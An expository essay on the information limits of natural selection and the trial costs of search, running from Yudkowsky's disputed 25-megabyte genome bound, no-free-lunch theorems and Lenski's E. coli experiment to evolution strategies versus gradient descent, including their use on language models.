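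In Watkins's model, Alice breeds from the half of the flies that best match an ideal genome. If she insists on exact copies and each digit mutates with probability μ = 0.001, she can maintain about 690 digits. With sexual reproduction and a genome of a million digits, she can send about 100,000 bits, although each digit is right only about 69% of the time. With sex, the limit grows as 1/μ² rather than 1/μ if the population is larger than about 1/(4μ), or 250 flies. Without sex, it grows only as ln N/μ, where N is the population size, so a clonal population would have to be impossibly large to match a sexual one. The model somewhat exaggerates the mixing because each child draws its digits from the whole parent population. In simulations with two parents per child, the capacity was a little lower.

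### The 25-megabyte genome

Readers interested in AI learned of the older limits largely from *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI, argued that a mammalian gene pool gains at most one bit of information per generation and that copying errors limit how much it can hold. Every harmful mutation eventually causes one death, even a mild one, because it spreads to more individuals before it kills. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. If selection can remove only about one error per generation, it can protect about 100 million letters. At 2 bits per letter, the meaningful part of the human genome would fit into 25 megabytes.

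The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in the comments that, if the argument was right, either it should be easier than expected for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, or 25 megabytes is enough for almost anything.

Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results contradicted it. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could keep grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate, as in Watkins's model. In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky later explained that the argument was wrong because, even if each mutation leads to one death, one death can remove many mutations. If a genome has G meaningful letters and an error rate m, each child acquires about mG new errors. Sexual mixing makes the number of errors vary between individuals by about √G, so removing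 the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √G. New errors and removals balance when G is about 1/m². At the mammalian error rate, G is about 10^16 letters, roughly three million times the length of the human genome. This figure assumes random mating and perfect elimination of the least fit, so it doesn't estimate what real mammals can keep, but it leaves no basis for the 25-megabyte ceiling.

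Wei Dai also disputed the one-bit limit itself, arguing that it takes about N bits to specify which half of N individuals is removed. Yudkowsky replied that this was not the information that ends up in the gene frequencies. Each was partly right. The upper bound derived by Hledík and colleagues is of the same order, 2N bits for a sexual population that loses half its members, but selection that strong falls far short of it.

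Other objections in the comments mattered less. Several readers pointed out that many mutations are harmless, but one commenter calculated that allowing for DNA changes that leave a protein unchanged would raise the ceiling only to about 40 megabytes. Another noted that many embryos die before birth, so selection acts on more offspring than are born. But the one-bit figure depends on the logarithm of the number of offspring, so it would rise only slowly.

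Aaronson first objected that a program may contain far more working code than the number of corrections its author made, because copied and random parts can also acquire a function. He withdrew the objection when he saw that the 25-megabyte argument was about keeping information, not gaining it. He then noted that an error-correcting code, which stores a message redundantly so that damage can be repaired, could in principle protect a genome of any length. He and Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had probably never produced one. But Watkins describes the long, loosely specified genomes that hold the most information as error-correcting codes in a sense. They need no special repair machinery, because many unreliable positions jointly determine a trait.

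The higher theoretical limits don't show that evolution was fast. In an addendum to his essay, Yudkowsky noted that species do not appear to gain thousands of bits per generation, and none of the later theory contradicts that. The later theory does undermine arguments that treat one bit per generation as a maximum. Worden, for example, allowed the brain a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, and concluded that no animal brain can contain more than about 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) of inherited design. For sexual species, a tenth of a bit is a guess about the average rate, not an upper limit.

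The human genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, of information from selection. Hledík and colleagues cite evidence that less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection. At 2 bits per letter, that part could hold at most about 110 megabytes, and it probably holds less because different sequences can often do the same job. The rest of the genome may also hold a substantial amount of information, spread so thinly that tests for selection on individual positions would miss it.

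## How the shape of a problem sets the number of trials

The number of trials a search needs depends on the problem as well as the method. The one-parent, one-child algorithm finds a hidden string of 100 digits in about 1,070 trials if every correct digit earns a point. Under other scoring rules, a string of the same length can take thousands of trials or more than 10^30. Biologists and computer scientists call the assignment of a score to every possible design a *fitness landscape*. They picture each score as the height of a point on a map where similar designs lie close together. A search that makes small changes does well where the ground slopes up towards good designs.

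### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible landscapes, no search method is better than any other. The theorem covers methods that never test a design twice and learn nothing except the scores of the designs they test. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states that if every assignment of scores to designs is equally likely, any given sequence of scores has the same probability under every method. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores, such as the best one found so far, therefore has the same average for all methods.

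Suppose there are three designs and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible landscapes. Whichever design a method tests first scores 1 in four of them, and in those four, each untested design scores 1 in two and 0 in two. The first result therefore doesn't help predict the other scores, so no rule for choosing the next trial can beat a random choice when averaged over all eight landscapes. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that even a method that deliberately moves towards lower scores succeeds as often as one that moves towards higher ones.

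The result depends on including landscapes with no pattern, which make up nearly the whole set. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that when the landscapes in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the designs always produces another landscape in the set. With three designs and two scores, only 15 of the 255 possible sets meet this condition, and the share becomes negligible as the number of designs grows.

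The hidden-string problem with one point per digit fails the test. Its 99-point strings are always one digit away from the 100-point string, but shuffling the scores could put them much further away. Search methods can therefore perform differently on this problem, and blind search needs more than 10^26 times as many trials as methods that keep partial successes.

### Five ways to score 100 digits

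The table shows how long the one-parent, one-child algorithm takes under five scoring rules when each digit flips with probability 1/100. In the last column, the probability is 1/200 because the string is longer.

| What earns points | Expected trials for 100 digits | Increase for 200 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Every correct digit | about 1,070 | 2.3 times |
| Correct digits before the first error | about 8,570 | 4 times |
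| Every correct digit, but the last three errors must go at once | about 2.7 million | 8 times |
| Only the complete string | about 2 × 10^30 | 10^30 times |
| Every wrong digit, but the complete string scores highest | about 10^200 | 10^260 times |

When digits count only in order, a child with i correct digits before its parent's first error improves only if the mutation corrects that error and spares those i digits. If each digit flips with probability p, the chance is p(1 − p)^i. The digits after the first error don't affect the score, so they are random. When the search corrects one error, the next digit is already right half the time, and the search has to wait at only half of the positions. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives the expected number of trials as

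½ × Σ 1/(p(1 − p)^i), summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

At p = 1/n this is about 0.86n². Better settings reduce it only moderately. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) gives 0.77n² for the best fixed mutation rate, 1.59/n, and 0.68n² for a rate that falls as the score rises. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives n²/2 for flipping exactly one random digit per trial. For 100 digits, that is still 5,000 trials, compared with 450 when the digits count independently.

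Larger rounds waste few trials here. Doerr and colleagues found that one child per round still uses the fewest, but that larger rounds add far fewer trials than they do when the digits are independent. With 100 children per round, the search would take at most about 115 rounds and 11,500 trials. Even larger rounds bring diminishing returns, because a correct digit further along doesn't raise the score until every digit before it is right.

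In the third problem, strings with one or two errors score lower than strings with three. The search quickly reaches three errors, and then it has to flip exactly those three digits in one trial. The chance of that is about one in 2.7 million. For a gap of k digits, the wait is about e·n^k trials. A higher mutation rate helps because this last step takes nearly all the time. With a gap of five digits, raising the probability of flipping each digit from 1/100 to 5/100 cuts the wait from 26 billion trials to about 420 million. A search that flips only one digit per trial never reaches the correct string.

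If only the complete target string earns a score, the no-free-lunch theorem applies in full, because shuffling the scores just moves the target to another string. The evolutionary algorithm then takes about three times as many trials as a blind search that never repeats a string, because the algorithm often retests strings.

The last landscape is *deceptive*, meaning that its slopes lead away from the best design. The algorithm almost always climbs to the string with every digit wrong and then has to flip all 100 at once. Blind search would be 10^170 times faster. Landscapes are often *rugged* instead, with many peaks of different heights, so a climbing search may stop on a low one.

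### Improving many genes at once

Some arguments against evolution treat it as a search in which only the complete string scores. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, answer them with a guessing game. A player must find a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters. If the player guesses the whole word afresh in each round, the game takes K^L rounds on average. In their alternative, the player learns which letters are right, keeps those, and guesses only the rest. Any one letter is right within r rounds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^r, and all L are right with that probability raised to the power L. The average number of rounds is then about

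ln L / ln(K/(K − 1)),

which is roughly K ln L.

Wilf and Ewens apply the formula to 20,000 genes that each need an improvement. In a population with a million births a year and about five relevant new mutations per newborn, each gene receives 250 mutations a year. If one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement, each gene has about a 1 in 40 chance of improving each year. With K = 40 and L = 20,000, there are about 10^32,000 possible words, but the game takes only about 390 rounds, or 414 with the formula's smaller terms. Each round is a year with a million births, so the search still takes some 400 million trials.

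The game leaves out the time an improvement takes to spread. Wilf and Ewens also acknowledge that chance eliminates many improvements while they are still rare. Their central assumption is that an improvement in one gene helps regardless of the other genes, as in the problem with independent digits. The argument refutes calculations that require every improvement to appear at once, but it doesn't show how long real evolution takes.

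### Searching without a slope

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, studied populations that get no guidance from selection until a gene is already close to a new function. For example, a gene of 1,000 DNA letters might work if it matches an ideal sequence in at least half of its positions, while all other sequences are equally useless. A random sequence matches in only a quarter of its positions on average, and mutation tends to keep it there. If a fraction d of the positions is wrong, a random mutation corrects a wrong position with probability d/3, because only one of the three other letters is right. It spoils a correct position with probability 1 − d. These probabilities are equal when d = 3/4.

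Only about one sequence in 10^64 lies inside this target, and a drifting population needs a similar number of steps to find it. Life on Earth has had time for at most about 10^14 bacterial generations. Running 10^30 such searches in parallel, roughly one for every bacterial cell on the planet, would still have only about a one in 10^20 chance of success. A quantity is *exponential* if it multiplies with every letter added to the sequence, and *polynomial* if it grows only as a fixed power of the length. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that if a single search starting far from the target takes exponential time, no polynomial number of parallel searches is likely to succeed in polynomial time. Recombination doesn't make the search feasible either, since it saves at most a factor proportional to the gene's length.

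Their proposed solution is a *regeneration process*. Suppose gene duplication keeps producing copies that are only three mutations from the target. The probability that a copy's next three mutations are the right ones is 6/3,000³, or about one in 4.5 billion. Most copies drift away and never return, so a single search from this starting point still takes exponential time on average. But because each copy starts close to the target, several billion short parallel attempts are likely to include a success, and the number required grows only as the cube of the gene's length.

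In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Wilke (2014) calls this close to a tautology, because it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. He compares the exponential result to William Dembski's argument that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, evolution can do no better than random guessing. He thinks only experiments can show which landscapes organisms face, and cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees. Wilke doesn't dispute the mathematics, and the regeneration process can be tested. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest damaging a working gene with a few mutations and checking whether many restarted searches recover its function where one long search fails.

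### What selection can learn from a total score

Whether a landscape has a useful slope depends partly on what kind of mechanism has to evolve. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant considered a cell that must respond correctly to n conditions, each of which may be present or absent. For every combination x, the ideal response f(x) is +1 or −1, and the cell's present circuit gives a response r(x). If D(x) is how often the combination occurs, the circuit's performance is

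Perf = Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x),

summed over all combinations. A perfect circuit scores 1, and a circuit that is right half the time scores 0.

In each generation, a limited number of mutant circuits are tested under a limited number of conditions. A mutant that performs noticeably better than the current circuit replaces it. If there is none, a mutant that performs about as well replaces it instead. Valiant calls a class of functions *evolvable* if this process reaches a performance above 1 − ε, with probability above 1 − ε, from any starting circuit and for any target in the class. The numbers of mutants, tests and generations may grow only polynomially in n and 1/ε.

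Rules such as "respond when conditions 1 and 4 are both present" are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Each mutation adds, removes or swaps one condition, so with n possible conditions a rule has only about n² mutations. Valiant proved that a sequence of detectable improvements leads to the target rule.

Parity rules, which give a response when an odd number of the conditions in some set are present, are not evolvable. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, any two different parity rules agree exactly half the time, so a rule with one wrong condition scores 0, the same as a rule with 50 wrong. This landscape is as flat as the one in which only the complete string scores, and Valiant's result shows that building the circuit differently doesn't help. Yet parity rules are easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives one equation about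 which conditions belong to the set, and for 100 conditions, slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to identify the set. Selection fails because it acts only on a total score over many experiences.

Valiant also proved that any evolvable class can be learned from *statistical queries*, which ask what share of examples has a given property. Vitaly Feldman later showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned by asking only how well a proposed function performs. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* summarises this result.

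### Long climbs and early stops

A fitness landscape can have a single peak and still take too long to climb. The cause is *epistasis*, in which the effect of one genetic change depends on other genes. If every change is either always helpful or always harmful, the landscape has a single peak and any uphill path reaches it within n steps, where n is the number of genes and each gene has two variants. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that this guarantee no longer holds when a change can be helpful or harmful depending on the rest of the genome. Some of these landscapes have one peak and a path of fewer than n uphill steps to it from every point, but the number of steps a population needs if it moves uphill at random grows exponentially with the cube root of n.

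Always choosing the best available change can be slow too. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a construction in which adding two digits to the string turns a climb of k steps into one of 2(k + 1) steps. A two-digit string takes 2 steps, a four-digit string takes 6, and a 100-digit string takes about 2.25 × 10^15. Two uphill changes would be enough to reach the peak from the starting string, but the search begins with a different change because its immediate gain is larger.

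Biologists often study epistasis with the *NK model*. A genome has N sites, each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on K other sites, and the contributions add up. K = 0 is the case of independent digits, and a higher K makes the landscape more rugged. Kaznatcheev proved that even with K = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak is exponentially long. If a standard conjecture of computer science holds, every evolutionary process, even one with a large population or recombination, is slow to reach any local peak on some of these landscapes.

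These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in nature. Biologists usually draw the contributions in the NK model at random. Kaznatcheev avoided doing so because no evidence supports any particular distribution. The complete maps of real landscapes he reviewed covered at most six sites. He reproduces two maps, one from the bacterium *E. coli* with a single peak and one from a malaria parasite with two peaks.

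At the maximum value of K, a search stops early instead, because every genotype has its own random fitness, unrelated to that of its neighbours. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, consider a bacterium with 5,000,000 DNA sites, which has 15 million possible single changes. About half of them improve a random starting genotype. With each improvement, the share of neighbours that are better still shrinks, and its natural logarithm falls by about one on average. The population therefore stops improving after about ln(15,000,000), or 17, beneficial changes.

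By then, only about one site in 300,000 has changed and the rest of the genome is still the random starting sequence, yet any further change at any site would lower fitness. The final genotype is roughly as fit as the best of 15 million random ones, which corresponds to about 24 bits of selection. A biologist who counted the sites under selection, at two bits each, would instead credit evolution with 10 million bits. That count would be right without epistasis, because selection would then correct about three-quarters of the sites and reach the best of all genotypes.

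Real genomes lie between these extremes. The 110-megabyte ceiling for the human genome comes from the same kind of count, so selection may have shaped much less of the sequence than that.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski began the longest-running test of these questions in 1988, with twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks of glucose solution. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to a fresh flask, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). The bacteria go through about 6.6 generations as they multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer. The laboratory also periodically freezes samples, which it can revive later. After three years in Texas, the experiment resumed in Michigan on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the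 coli* (2025), and reached 82,500 that autumn. At that pace, an uninterrupted run would reach about 85,000 in early December 2026.

Twenty years before *Microbial Experimental Evolution* appeared, a biologist might have predicted that the populations would reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. All of them were still improving after 61,500. Olena, in *Ever Evolving E. coli*, reports Lenski's 2013 finding that fitness seems to have no upper limit. *Microbial populations under selection* (2020) derives a curve of this kind for bacteria that grow in daily cycles:

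f(τ) = (1 + 2(1 + q)τ)^(1/(2(1 + q))).

Here f is fitness relative to the ancestor and τ is rescaled time. The number q determines how quickly the benefit of a new mutation shrinks as fitness rises. A smaller benefit slows progress because each successful mutation adds less and fewer mutations survive. If q were 4, going from a fitness of 1.5 to 2 would take 17 times as long as going from 1 to 1.5.

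Kaznatcheev's *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* connects this slow, unending rise to landscapes whose peaks are out of reach. On such landscapes, the advantage of nearby mutants must fall as a power law rather than exponentially. But the 2020 model produces a power law from diminishing benefits alone, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve which kind of landscape the bacteria are on.

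### Replaying the citrate innovation

The flasks also contain citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* can't normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to do so. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the ability to an accidental duplication of a stretch of DNA. The duplication placed a copy of a citrate-transport gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen, which allowed only weak growth on citrate. Further mutations, including one that activated a second transport gene, let the bacteria use citrate fully by about 33,000 generations, and the new type took over. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after 30 years.

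Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague used the frozen samples to test whether this was a rare accident or depended on earlier changes. They restarted evolution from many points in the population's history. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that they tested 40 trillion cells and found only a handful of new citrate users. Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* reports none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. The researchers concluded that some mutation had made citrate use easier to evolve by generation 20,000. Finding none among the ancestor's 8.4 trillion cells rules out, with 95% confidence, an ancestral rate above about one new citrate user in 2.8 trillion cells.

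Leon and colleagues then inserted the switched-on transport gene directly into older strains. It raised fitness by 2.4% in bacteria from just before the innovation and by about 1% in the original ancestor, near the limit of what the test could detect. It lowered fitness in 11 of 23 strains from other points in the history, by more than 20% in five of them. The first step may therefore have been slightly useful from the beginning, then become harmful in much of the population, and later become useful again.

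Leon and colleagues attribute the long wait to competition. Early in the experiment, many mutations improved growth on glucose by more than 1%. A weak citrate user would have lost to cells with these mutations before it could acquire the mutations for full citrate use. Such a mutant could survive long enough only after progress on glucose had slowed.

More cells would have made the rare duplication more likely to arise, but would have done less to help it survive, because a larger population also produces more competing glucose mutants. In strains where the duplication was harmful, most of the additional cells carrying it would have died out. Those lineages first needed other mutations to make the duplication useful again, and these took more generations to accumulate.

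## What a gradient is worth in trials

The bacteria in Lenski's flasks have to produce mutants before selection can move them toward higher fitness, whereas gradient descent calculates the direction of improvement from a single candidate. On a smooth landscape with d adjustable numbers, one gradient can be worth about d trials but takes only about as much computation as three. It is worth more trials when the scores are noisy and fewer when only a few directions affect the score.

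### Computing every slope at once

*Backpropagation*, the reverse pass through a neural network, uses the stored results of the forward run to work out, step by step, how much a small change in each intermediate result would change the final score. Suppose one step multiplied 2 by 3, and the reverse pass has already found that each extra unit in the product raises the score by 5. Each extra unit in the first factor then raises the score by 3 × 5 = 15, and each extra unit in the second raises it by 2 × 5 = 10. Each forward multiplication therefore requires two more in reverse, however many parameters the calculation contains.

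Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that if a function consists of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, a program can compute it and all its slopes in at most four times as many operations as the function alone. More precisely, a function with A additions and M multiplications needs at most 2A + M additions and 3M multiplications when the slopes are included. A neural network performs about one addition per multiplication, so its factor is about three. This matches language model training, which uses six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the score and four to compute the slopes.

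A search that uses only scores could measure the slopes by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the network after each change. With a million parameters, that takes 1,000,001 runs, including one with no changes.

### Estimating the gradient from random changes

An evolution strategy changes all the parameters at once. In each round it makes N copies of the current parameters θ and adds a different list of random numbers, ε, to each copy. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a small factor σ scales them down. The program scores every copy and computes

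ĝ = (1/(N·σ)) × Σ [F(θ + σε) − F(θ)] × ε,

where F is the score and the sum runs over all N copies. Each copy pulls the parameters towards its own random changes if it scored better than the original, and away from them if it scored worse.

On average, this estimate equals the gradient. If the true slopes are g₁, g₂ and so on, a small perturbation changes the score by σ(g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + …). Multiplying by ε₁ and dividing by σ gives g₁ε₁² + g₂ε₁ε₂ + …. The average of ε₁² is 1, and the average of ε₁ε₂ is 0 because the two are independent, so only g₁ remains. The same holds for every other parameter. Subtracting F(θ) leaves the average unchanged but removes a lot of noise. Salimans and colleagues got the same effect by testing each perturbation along with its mirror image, −ε.

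The average is correct, but a single estimate can be far off. To see how far, choose axes so that the first one points along the true gradient, and let the gradient have length 1. The estimate's component along this axis is the average of N values of ε₁², which is close to 1. Its component along each of the other d − 1 axes is an average of N products such as ε₁ε₂, with mean 0 and variance 1/N. Together these sideways components have a squared length of about d/N. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which measures their alignment, is therefore about

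1/√(1 + d/N) = √(N/(N + d)).

*An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching formula for the error, whose expected square is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient.

Poor alignment matters because sideways movement reduces the gain on a curved landscape. If the landscape has the same curvature c in every direction, a step of h times the estimate gains about h − (c/2)·h²·(1 + d/N). With the best h, the gain is N/(N + d) times that of the best gradient step, and this fraction is the square of the alignment. The table applies this to a model with a million parameters.

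| Perturbations per round | Alignment | Angle to the true gradient | Progress per round, compared with a gradient step | Perturbations needed to match one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 89.4° | 0.01% | about 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 84.3° | 1% | about 1,010,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 45° | 50% | about 2,000,000 |

With 100 perturbations per round, the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient, and the search needs about 10,000 rounds to match one gradient step. With 10,000 perturbations per round, it needs about 101 rounds, for nearly the same total number of trials. Using more perturbations per round therefore reduces the number of rounds almost proportionally here, until the number of perturbations approaches the number of parameters.

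### What mathematicians have proved

The factor of d also appears in formal theorems, mostly about *convex* problems, where the loss landscape is bowl-shaped and has no separate valleys in which a search could get stuck. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov 2011, later published with Vladimir Spokoiny) proves that a search using random directions needs at most on the order of d times as many steps as gradient descent if the landscape is smooth. If the landscape has sharp creases, the guarantee worsens to d² for a search that compares two scores.

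Nesterov also tested random search on a smooth function that is hard for gradient methods. To reach the highest accuracy tested, gradient descent took 7,654 steps and random search took about 31,000d, or about 4d times as many. Twenty runs differed by only about 1%. He thought the extra factor of four probably came from his cautious step size.

Training on randomly drawn examples adds noise, because some examples are harder than others. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) compares three kinds of feedback for convex problems with limited slopes. To come within ε of the lowest average loss, a method with gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² steps. With d parameters, a method that scores two candidates on the same example needs d/ε² steps, and one that gets a single score per example needs at least d²/ε². For a million parameters and ε = 0.1,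 in suitable units, these come to 100, 100 million and 100 trillion steps.

The second score helps so much because the program scores both candidates on the same example, so the example's difficulty cancels out when it subtracts one score from the other, leaving the effect of the perturbation. Scoring m perturbations per example reduces the number of steps to about (1 + d/m)/ε², so about d scores per step are as good as a gradient. No method that works from such scores can do better by more than a constant factor. Duchi and colleagues add that if each slope took as much computation as a score, gradients would offer no saving. Gradients have an advantage because backpropagation computes all the slopes with far less computation than that.

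Sometimes two candidates can't be scored under the same random conditions, as when each plays its own game against an unpredictable opponent. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) assumed fresh noise in every score and a bowl-shaped function that curves upwards in every direction. They proved that with d parameters, the error remaining after T scores is at least of order √(d/T), whereas noisy gradients reduce it in proportion to 1/T. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many scores but only ten times as many gradients. This is because a candidate at a small distance x from the bottom of the bowl is worse than the best point by only roughly x², which noise easily hides, while the slope is proportional to x and so shrinks more slowly near the bottom.

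Jamieson and colleagues also considered a search that can only compare two candidates to find which is better, as when an optician asks a patient to choose between two lenses. With bell-curve noise, the error falls at the same rate in T as with numerical scores, but the guaranteed error for their algorithm grows faster with the number of parameters, as √(d³/T). If comparisons stayed equally reliable however similar the candidates were, the error could fall much faster, roughly exponentially in √(T/d).

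### When only a few directions matter

All these results are stated in terms of the number of parameters, but a landscape may be much simpler than that number suggests. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a quantity from a list of inputs. Listing every input twice doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. The evolution strategy behaves exactly as before if its perturbations and steps are made smaller.

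*Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) replaces d with an *effective dimension*, which in its simplest form is the sum of the landscape's curvatures in all directions. Suppose a model has a million parameters, but the landscape has a curvature of 1 in only 100 directions and 0.00001 in the rest. The curvatures add up to about 110. If the gradient lies within the 100 strongly curved directions, 110 replaces a million in the progress formula, and a round of 100 perturbations achieves about 47% of the progress of a gradient step instead of 0.01%.

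The alignment is still only 0.01 in this example, so alignment can be a poor guide to progress. Nearly all the sideways movement is in directions that hardly affect the score. This may partly explain why evolution strategies have recently worked on language models with billions of parameters. The sideways movement does accumulate, though. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) shows that on a flat landscape with noisy scores, the parameters drift at random. Their expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to both the number of rounds and the number of parameters, and shrinks as the number of perturbations per round rises.

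A search can also improve its estimates by choosing better perturbations. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, but they affect the rest of the network only through the 1,000 outputs. Hübotter and colleagues explain that perturbing the outputs, then calculating the implied parameter changes, reduces the squared error of the gradient estimate by a factor of about 1,000. Perturbing outputs requires a separate score for each example, and the benefit shrinks if the search perturbs many layers at once. Their own method perturbs the parameters instead, but favours directions in which the layer's inputs are strong. In their tests, its estimates aligned better with the true gradient than those from uniform noise.

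*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) likewise found that perturbations aimed along the gradient gave better estimates when the slope was large in only a few dimensions. Those tests had just 16 dimensions, and in practice a search has to estimate that direction.

### The experiments of 2017

Until 2017, many researchers thought evolutionary methods would fail on networks with more than about 10,000 parameters, so the Atari results of Salimans and colleagues came as a surprise. Their evolution strategy, running on 720 processors, beat the published scores of a gradient-based method on 23 games and scored lower on 28. Larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones, although we would expect them to do worse if the number of trials needed simply grew in proportion to the number of parameters, d.

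They also trained small networks to control simulated bodies. On the two hardest tasks in the main comparison, hopping and walking in two dimensions, the evolution strategy needed seven to eight times as much simulated experience as a well-tuned gradient-based method to reach the same final performance. On four easier tasks it needed between 0.3 and 1.2 times as much. A three-dimensional walking task took 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440, so 80 times as many cores made training about 66 times faster. In all these tests, the gradient-based methods had to estimate the gradient from rewards, which carry little information, because no exact gradient was available.

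*On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) removed that handicap by using a task with exact gradients. The task was to train a network of 3,274,634 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, in batches of 50 images. At each step, they compared the evolution strategy's estimate of the gradient with the one from backpropagation. The correlation between the two averaged 3.9% with 10,000 perturbed copies of the network per step, and reaching 20% took about 274,000 copies.

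The alignment formula predicts 5.5% and 28% for these numbers of copies. It gives the observed 3.9% and 20% if two copies count as one perturbation, as they would in mirrored pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not mention using pairs, so this explanation is only a guess.

After 2,000 steps with 10,000 copies per step, the network trained by the evolution strategy classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. The evolution strategy ran the network on 20 million batches. Gradient descent used 2,000 batches, which took about as much computation as 6,000 forward runs, so it did better with roughly 3,300 times less computation.

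Even so, 97% is far higher than we would expect from the alignment alone. If the landscape had curved equally in all directions, 2,000 steps at 3.9% alignment would have made about as much progress as three gradient steps. Three batches of 50 images are far too few to train such a network, so most of its three million directions must have mattered little.

Testing larger populations directly would have taken a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues imitated them by adding random noise to exact gradients. At 10,000 copies, the imitation followed the real learning curve almost perfectly. After 40,000 steps, the noisy gradients gave a final accuracy of 98.39% when their correlation with the exact gradients was 4%, and 98.99% when it was 20%, close to the 99.11% of plain gradient descent.

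They also raised accuracy after 2,000 steps from 96.99% to 97.44%, with little extra computation, by giving each copy its own random selection of images instead of having all copies share one batch. With 10,000 copies, separate selections make the estimate cover far more of the training set, though they seem to go against the advice to score candidates on the same example. A separate network with 28,938 parameters eventually reached 99% with 50,000 copies per step, but only about 98.7% with 10,000.

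### Where scores are still useful

Some scores, such as the number of correct answers on a test, have no useful gradient. Most tiny parameter changes leave that number the same and a few make it jump, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An evolution strategy avoids this problem by improving the average score of many randomly perturbed copies of the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) notes that this average has a gradient even if the score itself has jumps.

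Suppose a model passes a test if its single parameter is above 0 and fails otherwise. At −0.5 the slope is zero, so gradient descent can't move. But if we make many copies of the model and add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each copy's parameter, about 16% of them pass. This pass rate rises as the original parameter moves towards 0, with a slope of about 0.48 at −0.5. The same approach works when a model contains discrete choices, such as picking one of several actions. It only works if the noise is large enough for some copies to score differently, and on a wide plateau that may almost never happen.

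Long chains of decisions cause a different problem, because they make gradient estimates noisier. A common way to train a model that acts is to randomise its actions and estimate from the final reward which of them helped. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of this estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions, because each one adds its own noise. An evolution strategy draws its noise once, before the attempt begins, so the length of the attempt doesn't add to the variance in this way. When they varied how often a program chose an action in the game Pong, by up to a factor of four, learning took around 100 updates at every setting. Gradient-based methods can reduce their noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, but this biases the estimate if an action has important effects much later.

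Even an exact gradient can be a poor guide when a calculation repeats the same operation many times. If each repetition magnifies a small change by 10%, the change is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 repetitions. The slope is then very steep but holds only over a tiny distance, so a step of normal size may overshoot badly. Averaging over perturbed copies smooths out such slopes.

In other cases the gradient exists but is impractical to compute. Nesterov mentions old simulation software that would cost too much to rewrite, and calculations whose intermediate results don't fit in memory. Hübotter and colleagues are interested in brain-inspired chips and other physical devices that can run a network forwards but have no natural way to run it in reverse.

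## Evolution strategies on large language models

Researchers have used evolution strategies to improve language models with 7 billion parameters, trying just 30 perturbations per round, and sometimes reached a higher accuracy than they got from reinforcement learning. This is surprising because, with so few perturbations, the estimated gradient lies at an angle of about 89.996° to the true one. If the objective function curved equally in all directions, 500 rounds would make about two millionths of the progress of a single gradient step. The method works mostly because of where the models' earlier training on huge amounts of text had left their parameters.

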